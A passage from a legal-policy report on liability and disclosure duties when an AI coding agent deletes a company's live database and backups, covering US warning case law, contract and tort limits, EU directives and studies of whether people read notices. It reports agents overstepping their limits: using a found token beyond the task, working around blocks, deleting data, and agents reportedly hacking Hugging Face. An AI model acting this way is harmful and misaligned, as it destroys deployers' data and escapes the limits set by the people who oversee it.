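By the same reasoning, Anthropic's advice to skip permission checks only in an isolated environment resembles Ryobi's warnings. A deployer that ignored it and lost a live database would struggle to argue that Anthropic should have described that particular loss. "The agent may make mistakes" is more like Ortho's warning, but vaguer. A deployer has to decide whether to give the agent access to a live system, and the words "can delete your live database and its backups" could change that decision, just as the word "stroke" might have changed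 MacDonald's decision.

A warning's position and tone matter as well as its content. Abrams quotes an Ohio ruling that a warning can be inadequate because it is late, "reluctant in tone or lacking in a sense of urgency". Williams discusses *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), in which a child died after swallowing furniture polish. The bottle had a warning, but it was in the middle of text of the same size and colour, and the court let a jury decide whether that was adequate.

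PocketOS could make a similar complaint about where Railway put its caveat on backups. Railway could point to Williams, who approved of a short label on the cylinder and fuller instructions in a pamphlet. But Buckeye, the propane supplier, had stated the main hazard on the cylinder itself. By Crane's account, the page where PocketOS created its token had no warning.

### Customers who should already know

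A manufacturer normally has to warn everyone it can expect its product to endanger, not just the buyer. Under the learned intermediary rule, however, most courts let the manufacturer of a prescription drug warn only the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient. In *MacDonald*, the jury found that Ortho had warned the doctor adequately, so Ortho would have won under that rule.

Abrams made an exception for birth control pills. Healthy women usually choose the pill themselves, see the doctor about it only once a year and can't be expected to remember everything they hear. The manufacturer can also easily give them written information. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, counted only one earlier court that had departed from the usual rule for these pills. He thought that the doctor's professional judgement made it unnecessary to require manufacturers to warn patients as well.

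Employers can also act as intermediaries who pass warnings on to their workers. In *Cotton*, Buckeye had given the construction company a safety pamphlet, seen proper outdoor storage at several of its sites and offered to train its workers. The company declined the training because it had its own safety director and programme. The court held that Buckeye could reasonably rely on such a customer to instruct its employees.

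The sophisticated user defence applies when users have special training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician said he had developed lung disease from a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets too hot. The California Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer need not warn trained users about dangers they know or should know. The test is objective, so the defence applies even if the particular user did not know about a danger that someone with his training should know.

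*Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) limited when a supplier can rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others. Special Electric had supplied one variety of asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer of asbestos products, and William Webb later developed cancer after handling Johns-Manville pipes. The California Supreme Court said that a supplier must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn people further along the chain. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the evidence didn't establish that it knew how much more dangerous this variety was than others. There was also little evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a salesperson had told customers that this variety was safer than others. The court restored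 the jury's verdict for Webb.

*Johnson* is the best case for Cursor and Railway because PocketOS is a software company. Engineers should know that a token can give access to more than the task requires, and checking its permissions before storing it is ordinary good practice. But engineering training doesn't cover what one particular company's token can do, and at least one other Railway customer had misunderstood the same API call. *Webb* also favours PocketOS because its test concerns the specific danger. A deployer that built the database it connects an agent to would have a much weaker claim to ignorance.

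The case for treating PocketOS as sophisticated is strongest for facts about its own setup and weaker for facts about Railway's tokens. It is weakest for the agent's tendency to look for a workaround when blocked, which vendors and model makers are much better placed to test.

*Webb* is also relevant to Anthropic, which supplied the model to Cursor. Anthropic could argue that Cursor is an expert buyer and that it had told Cursor about the model's overeager behaviour in the system card. A court following *Webb* would then ask whether Anthropic had good reason to rely on Cursor to warn its customers. Crane mentions no such warning from Cursor. That doesn't show what Anthropic knew about Cursor's disclosures, which would matter more than what PocketOS read.

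### Dangers that come from another company's part

PocketOS lost its data because one company's agent used another company's token. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered products that become dangerous when combined. Several manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and blowers that needed asbestos insulation to work properly, and the Navy added the insulation later. Two sailors developed cancer. The manufacturers argued that they should not have to warn about asbestos they had never supplied.

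The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three, but it also refused to create a duty to warn of every foreseeable combination. A manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous when used as intended, and it has no reason to believe users will realise this. A product "requires" a part when, for instance, the manufacturer tells buyers to add it or the product would be useless without it. The dissenting justices would have left the warning to the company that made the dangerous part, which usually knows most about it. The decision applies only to maritime law, so state courts do not have to follow it.

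The word "requires" would help Cursor on the token, because a coding agent can do useful work without a Railway token, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that Cursor told PocketOS to give the agent one. Railway's service doesn't need an agent either, so each company could say that the customer combined the two products. PocketOS would have to argue that agents are useful largely because they can act on other services, and that vendors design them to work with whatever credentials they find or receive. That argument comes close to the foreseeability rule that the Supreme Court rejected.

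Cursor's agent could not work without a language model, so if a court applied *DeVries*, Cursor couldn't avoid a duty to warn about the model's behaviour merely because Anthropic had made it. The dissenters' approach would put that duty on Anthropic, but PocketOS had bought its agent from Cursor and had less reason to look for warnings from anyone else.

### Dangers that emerge after the sale

A seller's duty to warn may continue after the sale. In 1993 the farmer Leo Lovick stood under the folded wing of a Wil-Rich cultivator to remove a pin, and the wing fell on him because a part that should have held it up had broken. Wil-Rich had received its first report of such an accident ten years earlier, and eight more followed. Its competitor Deere began a safety programme for a similar machine in 1983, and Wil-Rich knew about it by 1987. Wil-Rich put a new warning on the machines it made from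 1988 but did not start notifying existing owners until 1994.

Cady (1999), in *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, adopted section 10 of the Third Restatement for Iowa. A seller has to warn existing customers if all four of these conditions hold:

- It knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people at risk and reasonably assume that they don't know about it.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
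- The risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 of the machines, and the one that injured Lovick had belonged to at least two owners. Lovick had won just over $2 million, but the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't told the jury to weigh these practical difficulties.

Cloud companies and agent vendors can find their customers far more easily. Railway knows which accounts hold active tokens and could show them a message the next time they log in. An agent vendor can do the same inside its product. The condition that the company knew of a substantial risk is harder to meet, since one forum post about a deleted volume might seem like an isolated mistake. Railway could also argue that its API documentation already described the danger, so it had no reason to assume that customers didn't know. That argument would weaken as more customers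 reported being surprised.

### Whether anyone would have heeded the warning

A claimant also has to show that the missing warning caused the loss. This is difficult to prove, because the user never saw a warning and now has an incentive to say that one would have worked. Many American courts therefore apply a "heeding presumption": they presume that the user would have heeded an adequate warning unless the manufacturer produces contrary evidence. Courts often base this on comment j of the Second Restatement, which lets sellers assume that people will follow the warnings they give. It seems fair to make the same assumption about warnings that sellers should have given.

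In *Liriano*, the Second Circuit reached a similar result through different reasoning. Hobart argued that Liriano had no evidence that a warning would have made a difference. The judges answered that the law required a warning because such injuries tend to happen without one, so Hobart had to produce evidence that this accident was an exception. The Massachusetts Appeals Court also put the burden on the manufacturer in *Wolfe v. Ford Motor Company* (1978), where a tyre blew out on a truck whose owners said Ford should have warned them about overloading and underinflation.

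A Texas court took a stricter view in another tyre case, *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*. A water truck overturned in a fatal crash after a rear tyre blew out, and the claimants said that General Motors should have given better instructions. Hecht (1994) asked whether poor instructions can cause an accident that would not have happened if people had followed the instructions they were given. The court ruled for General Motors. The dissent accused the majority of deriding Texans as people who routinely ignore warnings. It would have required evidence about the particular user, such as evidence of drunkenness, illiteracy or carelessness.

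The presumption is often wrong about how people behave. Few people in the Android study looked at an app's permissions, and few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, but most people obeyed Firefox's malware warning. The presumption treats all warnings alike, although experiments can measure differences in how people respond to them.

There is still a good argument for the presumption. Suppose 100 customers suffer the same loss without a warning, and a proper warning would have prevented 17 of those losses. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that a warning would more likely than not have prevented the loss. On the statistics alone, each customer had a 17 percent chance of being saved, so all 100 would lose their cases and the vendor would pay nothing. The presumption makes the opposite error and may let all 100 win, but it gives the vendor a reason to provide the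 warning and to collect evidence about whether it works.

Crane's statement that PocketOS "would never have stored" the token resembles MacDonald's testimony, which Abrams said the jury was free to believe. The vendors' best reply would rely on *Cotton*. Williams thought it "utterly implausible" that one more word would have changed Cotton's behaviour, because Cotton knew that propane was flammable and had ignored his employer's instructions to close the valves. To make the same argument, Railway or Cursor would need evidence that PocketOS had read and ignored a relevant warning, and neither Crane's account nor Railway's contains any.

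A vendor could instead cite general evidence that customers ignore approval prompts. Anthropic's experiment, for example, suggests that another prompt would probably not have stopped a deletion. This evidence might defeat a claim about a missing prompt, but it would help the customer argue that the vendor should never have relied on prompts for protection.

### When a warning can't replace a safer design

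In 1970, Leslie Uloth, a labourer in Massachusetts, jumped onto the back step of a refuse truck, slipped and lost a foot under the compacting blade. The jury found that the manufacturers had designed the truck negligently but had not failed to warn him. The manufacturers appealed, arguing that the danger was obvious and that an adequate warning should be enough.

Abrams (1978) disagreed in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp*. A worker may have to choose between using a dangerous machine and losing the job, and no warning can prevent "instinctual reactions, momentary inadvertence, or forgetfulness". If a small design change would prevent a serious injury, the manufacturer can't escape liability by warning of the danger instead. The claimant has to show that a safer design was available and would not have cost too much or interfered too much with the machine's work.

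That conflicts with comment j of the Second Restatement, under which a product is not defective if it is safe when people follow its warning. The Texas Supreme Court rejected comment j in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). In that case, a 16-inch tyre had a clear label warning never to mount it on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. Roberto Martinez mounted the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, apparently thinking the rim was 16 inches, and the tyre exploded. He argued that a stronger, more uniform wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion, and that competitors had used such a wire for years. He didn't claim that the warning was inadequate.

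The court upheld the award of damages. It adopted the Third Restatement's position that a warning is only one factor in deciding whether a design is reasonably safe, because people may not see it, pay attention to it or have enough reason to follow it. The dissenting justices pointed out that few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried this label. The majority agreed this was relevant but left the jury to weigh it. The court's doubt that people follow warnings, which had helped the manufacturer in *Saenz*, counted against the manufacturer here.

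In *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994), law professor Howard Latin used research on how people think to argue that courts overrate warnings. He held that a warning should add to a reasonably safe design and never replace one. The Third Restatement cites his article in its notes. David Owen, a legal scholar, argues that courts misread comment j when they let a warning excuse a danger that the manufacturer could have removed.

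Even so, a clear warning can defeat a claim about design in some courts. Wilkinson accepted that manufacturers shouldn't be able to avoid liability "merely by slapping warning labels" on a dangerous product, but thought Hood's case was different. Hood had unscrewed the guards and kept working without them, which was not a lapse of attention.

A deployer that switches off every permission check despite a warning looks like Hood. An engineer who approves a bad command after fifty harmless ones looks more like Uloth, because the designer should expect inattention. PocketOS does not quite fit either case. It left a token in a file, which was careless if it knew what the token could do, but it had not removed any protection.

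Railway would have a harder time defending its design. It already delayed deletions made in its dashboard, so PocketOS could argue that the same delay was practical for the API. Railway has since added that delay to the API, but American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. Railway might answer that some customers needed automated deletions to take effect immediately, and a jury would have to weigh that need against the loss of a database and its backups.

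For Cursor, the safer design would be an enforced limit on which credentials the agent could read or which requests it could send. Cursor could argue that its customers buy an agent to work across files and services, and that a strict limit would interfere with that work. PocketOS would need evidence that a workable limit would have prevented this deletion without making the agent much less useful.

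## Which disclosure duties bind agent vendors now, and who pays for deleted data?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require an agent vendor to tell a business customer what its agent could delete. Vendors must not mislead customers about safety, and in the EU they owe consumers more information than they owe companies. In the United States, whether a vendor has to pay for a loss depends mostly on the contract and on how courts classify software and data. New EU liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate private individuals, not businesses.

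No lawsuit or settlement over data deleted by an agent appears to be public, though some customers may have settled privately or gone to arbitration. In the closest case, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September 2026 after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The group isn't an OpenAI customer that lost data, so even a clear win wouldn't settle who pays for a deleted database.

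### Is an AI agent a product?

Under strict liability in American product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defect even if it was careful. This rule applies only to products. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, but software can both convey ideas and perform actions.

The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's defence that the chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about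 ideas expressed in the conversations.

That distinction would help a deployer, because deleting a volume is an action and a complaint that the agent had no enforced limit is about design. The judge also let Garcia claim that the company should have warned her, without requiring her to show that she usually read warnings. But the judge noted that people who didn't read a product's warning can't blame the wording for their injury. A deployer that never opened the documentation could lose on that point.

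The *Garcia* ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. The National Law Review notes that she refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents the case as part of a trend that began with social media, in which courts look at what software does and how its maker designed it.

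Later rulings have not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026, a California judge grouped a series of lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the name is not a ruling on that question. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against the company, but he was ruling on its overlap with cases in state courts, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, most recently in a Florida case covered in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

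Customers may have to sue for negligence instead, which requires proving that the vendor was careless. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts think AI is useful to society. Another law professor, Anat Lior, argues that courts can often infer fault without examining how a system works inside, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. An agent that deletes a live database during an unrelated task looks similar, except that the deployer supplied the credentials, so the vendor can argue that the deployer may have been at fault.

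### Why a business may have no tort claim

Strict liability and negligence both belong to tort law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract. A business that sues in tort over deleted data will probably face the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

The US Supreme Court adopted a version of the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Transamerica Delaval built turbines for four supertankers that malfunctioned and damaged themselves. The companies that chartered the ships sued in tort for repairs and lost income. The Court held that a manufacturer selling to businesses has no duty in tort to stop its product from damaging itself, because the buyer can bargain for a warranty. Most states have a similar rule.

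A deployer could argue that the agent damaged the database, since the economic loss rule normally allows claims for damage to "other property", but it isn't certain that data qualifies. A federal appeals court decided in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data was not "tangible property" under an insurance policy. But in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court let a man sue a company for withholding electronic records from him, much as he could have for paper records. Neither court was applying the economic loss rule to deleted data, so a judge could draw on either decision.

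Some states also block tort claims for damage to other property if the buyer should have foreseen the loss when making the contract. In *Grams v. Milk Products* (2005), farmers switched to a cheaper milk substitute for their calves, and more of the calves died. Wisconsin's highest court barred the tort claim because the farmers had bought the product to raise healthy calves. A vendor could argue that a coding agent's effect on the customer's systems is just as central to the purchase.

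The rule most restricts claims for lost income. Because Railway recovered PocketOS's data, PocketOS could claim only for the disruption and the work of rebuilding bookings. Most American courts would probably treat that as a purely financial loss, since no property was permanently damaged.

A claim for deliberate concealment can avoid the rule. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the California Supreme Court allowed such claims between parties to a contract if the duty to speak comes from outside the contract and the concealment exposes the claimant to harm that the parties could not reasonably have expected. A vendor that knew its agent searched for unrelated credentials and hid this from customers would face some risk. It would be hard to accuse a vendor of hiding its agent's failure rate if it had published the figure, as Anthropic did for auto mode.

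The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims of damaged data sue, but it rules out claims for negligently designed software. It is also hard to apply to agents. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated a person and not the agent as the one accessing a computer under this law. Deciding which person that is remains difficult, and it might be the deployer that gave the agent its credentials.

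### When contract terms fail

If the deployer can't recover its losses under tort law and must rely on its contract, the "as is" clause and the cap on damages determine what it can recover. Nearly every state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. Courts often apply it to software that customers install, but are less consistent about online services. Under Article 2, conspicuous "as is" wording normally removes the unwritten promise that a product is fit for ordinary use.

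A vendor's claim that its guardrails prevent destructive commands may be an express warranty if it helped persuade the customer to buy. A general disclaimer elsewhere doesn't cancel an express warranty that it contradicts. But many contracts state that the signed text is the entire agreement, which can prevent the customer from relying on marketing pages in a dispute. A deployer that wants to rely on the guardrails should therefore get the contract to refer to the documentation that describes them.

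Courts usually enforce damages caps between businesses, with exceptions for serious misconduct. *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) concerned a company that monitored the fire alarm in a Manhattan skyscraper. A dispatcher misunderstood a phone call from the building and ignored alarm signals while a fire spread. New York's highest court held that the contract could protect the company from liability for ordinary carelessness but not for gross negligence, meaning conduct that shows "reckless indifference to the rights of others". It left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher's conduct was grossly negligent. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court refused to let a company cap damages for injuries it causes wilfully.

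One unexpected deletion probably wouldn't meet either standard. A vendor would face more legal risk if it had received many reports of the same failure and could have fixed it cheaply but did nothing.

### Misleading claims and silence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including those that harm small businesses. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The agency alleged that the accuracy on general text was 53 percent. A vendor that advertises protection against destructive actions also needs evidence that the protection works.

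It is harder to act against a vendor for saying nothing. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone opened the fuel cap. The company had known about the danger for years without properly warning owners. The FTC decided that this silence was not deceptive, because selling a tractor doesn't imply that it has no rare hazards. But it found the silence unfair because the injuries were severe, owners couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little.

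That is probably the closest federal law comes to a general duty to disclose a rare danger, and the reasoning fits a token that can unexpectedly delete backups. It has limited practical value to a deployer because the FTC chooses which cases to bring and customers can't sue under the federal statute. They can sue under many state consumer protection laws, though some exclude business customers.

### Bills and state laws

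The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would change much of this by treating AI systems as products and allowing federal claims over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, and it would restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In late September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, but their concern was misuse and hacking. A New Jersey proposal, covered in EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, would impose strict liability on chatbot providers, but a coding agent might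 not count as a chatbot.

California has two relevant laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. AB 316 doesn't require disclosure, but it bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", and that argument alone would not work in a California court. The company could still argue that the customer was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable.

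SB 53 requires the biggest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a developer could comply without mentioning deleted databases.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

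The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. Under the directive, people can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

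The new rules cover products that reach the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive still governs those placed on the market "before that date". Read literally, neither covers a product launched on that day. The 1985 directive has no provision for deleted data and left it unclear whether software was a product. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore remain under the old rules for as long as it is on sale.

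An update can bring a product under the new rules if the update is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard. Replacing the language model inside an agent might qualify. A vendor could argue that it had always planned to replace the model, so courts will probably have to decide how much planning counts as foresight.

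The directive covers the "destruction or corruption of data", but two limits exclude most of the losses described so far. Only natural persons can claim, not companies, and the data must not be used even partly for professional purposes. Physical property, by contrast, is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. If a faulty product ruined a laptop used for both work and family life, the owner could claim for the laptop but not for a spreadsheet on it that served both purposes. The stated reason for the stricter rule on data is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

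A vendor can't avoid liability with a warning alone. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider all the circumstances, including its labelling and instructions. According to the recitals, which guide interpretation of the directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". This is close to the Third Restatement's position on warnings and safer designs. Foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, so these rules would help a consumer who approved a bad command after dozens of harmless ones. If the consumer was also at fault, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

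Other provisions make such a claim easier to win:

- A vendor can't use its contract to exclude or cap this liability.
- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the vendor hand over relevant evidence, which could include logs and test results.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely, and the vendor must then disprove it.
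- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the vendor, which could include the company that made the language model.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. It also stresses that the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment an agent should not have made.

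A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove for any victim, including businesses, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that by late October the centrist parties were divided over whether to make one.

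### What EU law requires vendors to tell people

The Product Liability Directive contains no duty to inform customers before a loss. Deployers have to look for one in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products. The AI Act covers non-EU vendors that sell in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

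| EU rule | Who must inform whom | What they must disclose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Seller to consumer | Information that matters to the purchase, which can include risks | Already in force |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model maker to agent vendor | The model's capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer to affected users | Severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 |
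| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system to deployer | Accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II | Manufacturer to user | Foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks | 11 December 2027 |

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to what PocketOS needed. It requires providers to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable uses or misuses could create risks. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

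All three articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or acts as a safety component in critical infrastructure. A coding agent that maintains software for car rental firms isn't on the list. A customer that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can become its "provider" and take on the duty to write the instructions. The risks Article 13 covers are also limited to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a lost booking table would rarely involve.

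The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the regulation did not suspend the duties on makers of general-purpose models. Makers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

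Article 53 therefore already requires model providers to describe a model's limitations, but only to the companies that build on it. In Europe, Anthropic would have to give Cursor enough documentation to understand what a new model can and can't do. Article 53 doesn't require Cursor to pass this information on to a company like PocketOS.

The Cyber Resilience Act could eventually fill part of that gap, because its information duties protect business users too. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of data, as deleting a live database does. However, Annex II concerns "significant" cybersecurity risks, which the Act defines as those with a high likelihood of an incident with severe effects. A vendor could argue that destructive actions are severe but too rare to meet that definition. It could also dispute its duty to notify users after an incident by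 denying that a bad decision by its agent is a failure of the product's security. The Act's coverage is also clearer for software that customers install than for services they use only online.

### One deletion, two customers

Suppose two customers ask an agent launched in January 2027 to remove duplicate files. It deletes 20,000 family photographs belonging to one customer and the booking database of the other, a small company. Neither has a backup, and both had accepted terms that supply the agent "as is" and cap damages at $2,400, a year's fees.

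| Route to compensation | Consumer's photographs | Company's database |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Available if the agent was defective, and the cap doesn't apply | Not available |
| EU contract law | Remedies for a faulty digital service, with damages under national law | Depends on the contract and national law |
| US product liability or negligence | Possible, if the court accepts data as property | Possible, but the economic loss rule may bar it |
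| US contract law | Limited by the "as is" clause and the cap | Limited by the "as is" clause and the cap |
| US deception law | State law, if the vendor made a misleading claim | Some state laws, if the vendor made a misleading claim |

In the EU, the consumer could claim the cost of a data recovery service from the vendor, and possibly from the model maker. If the photographs could not be recovered, compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law. A free backup would have removed most of the claim, because under the directive, losing data that can be recovered at no cost does not automatically count as a financial loss.

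The consumer would also lose this claim if the photographs were used for a business, even a part-time one. If William Baude had been teaching in Europe, his claim for his lost syllabus and lecture notes would have failed because he used them for work, even though he is an individual. He would also have had little to claim, since Dropbox still had copies.

The company is worse off in both the US and Europe. If the liability cap is enforceable, the company can recover at most $2,400 from the vendor, and only if the vendor broke the contract. It has no contract with the model maker, so it would need a tort claim, which the economic loss rule might bar. It could also try to recover from its cloud provider, but that contract probably has a cap too. The company's own customers might have claims against it for failing to provide the service they paid for. Its prospects would be somewhat better in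 a country such as Germany, where courts review standard terms between businesses and generally won't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence.

Before the sale, the EU consumer was entitled to any information about risk that would matter to an average buyer's decision, although no court seems to have decided whether that includes an agent's tendency to delete files. The company was entitled to much less, and a vendor that made no safety claims would probably have broken no disclosure rule in either jurisdiction. A warning on the page where a deployer creates a token might have prevented the PocketOS loss, but none of these laws clearly requires one. The Cyber Resilience Act may not require one in December 2027 either, because Railway sells an online service.

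## Which formats change what buyers and deployers choose?

A vendor that wants to tell customers more than the law requires could put a clause in the contract, shorten its notices, accept a grade or label, or publish a file that other software can read. People may say they like a format that has no effect on what they do, so the most useful evidence is about what they opened, bought or agreed to pay. Almost all of this evidence comes from consumers, who lack a deployer's technical staff and its control over an agent's permissions.

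### Fine print

In theory, customers who read contract terms can protect those who don't. If enough readers refuse bad terms, a seller may offer everyone better ones to keep them as customers. Legal scholars and some courts have used this "informed minority" argument to resist regulation of standard contracts.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether such a minority exists by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part.

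In a 2009 version of the study, Bakos and colleagues also estimated that offering one customer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every customer who read the agreement. They thought this would probably remain true if 10 to 100 times as many people read it, or roughly 2 to 20 percent of shoppers. Other researchers have reported higher reading rates than the study found, but Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension online contractual terms* puts the top of the range at about 20 percent.

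Making the terms easier to find doesn't seem to change what buyers choose. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) tracked visits by about 47,000 households to 81 online software retailers. Displaying the licence more prominently had almost no effect on how many people read it. The few who read it were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided.

A large company may have a lawyer read an important contract and negotiate a clause about data loss. A small company that subscribes to a coding agent online is more like the shoppers in these studies. If 10,000 such customers behaved the same way, only 10 to 20 would open the terms.

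### Simplified notices

People might ignore terms because the terms are long and hard to understand. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested that explanation with a survey that asked for sensitive personal information. They compared how people responded to six versions of one privacy notice. They tested the simplification techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, as well as a warning box that lists only the practices people would least expect.

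The techniques for simplifying privacy notices all failed to "help inform respondents or affect their behavior", according to a summary quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016).

Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so readers might suspect that he found what he wanted to find. He and Chilton anticipated this and circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. That made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results, although researchers can still choose a design unlikely to detect an effect.

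In *User-friendly yet rarely read*, Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022) redesigned the consent screens for a health insurer's chatbot. Simpler language and a simpler interface helped people who read the screens understand how the company might use their data, but most people still missed important information. Simplification can therefore improve readers' comprehension without getting many more people to read.

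In testimony to the US Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) drew a much broader conclusion, that simplified disclosures about data privacy and security "will have no effect" on consumers or on the companies that collect their data. One experiment on privacy notices can't support a claim that general. Someone who answers a survey usually sees no immediate harm from revealing too much, but an engineer who learns that a token can delete the company's database knows what harm it could do. Evidence on grades and labels also suggests that some short disclosures affect choices.

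### Hygiene grades

Los Angeles County inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers didn't see the results at the door. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result in the window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while restaurants below 70 had to display their numerical score.

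In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspections happened at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first hygiene grade card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display a card, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for those with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and fell by 1 percent for those with a C.

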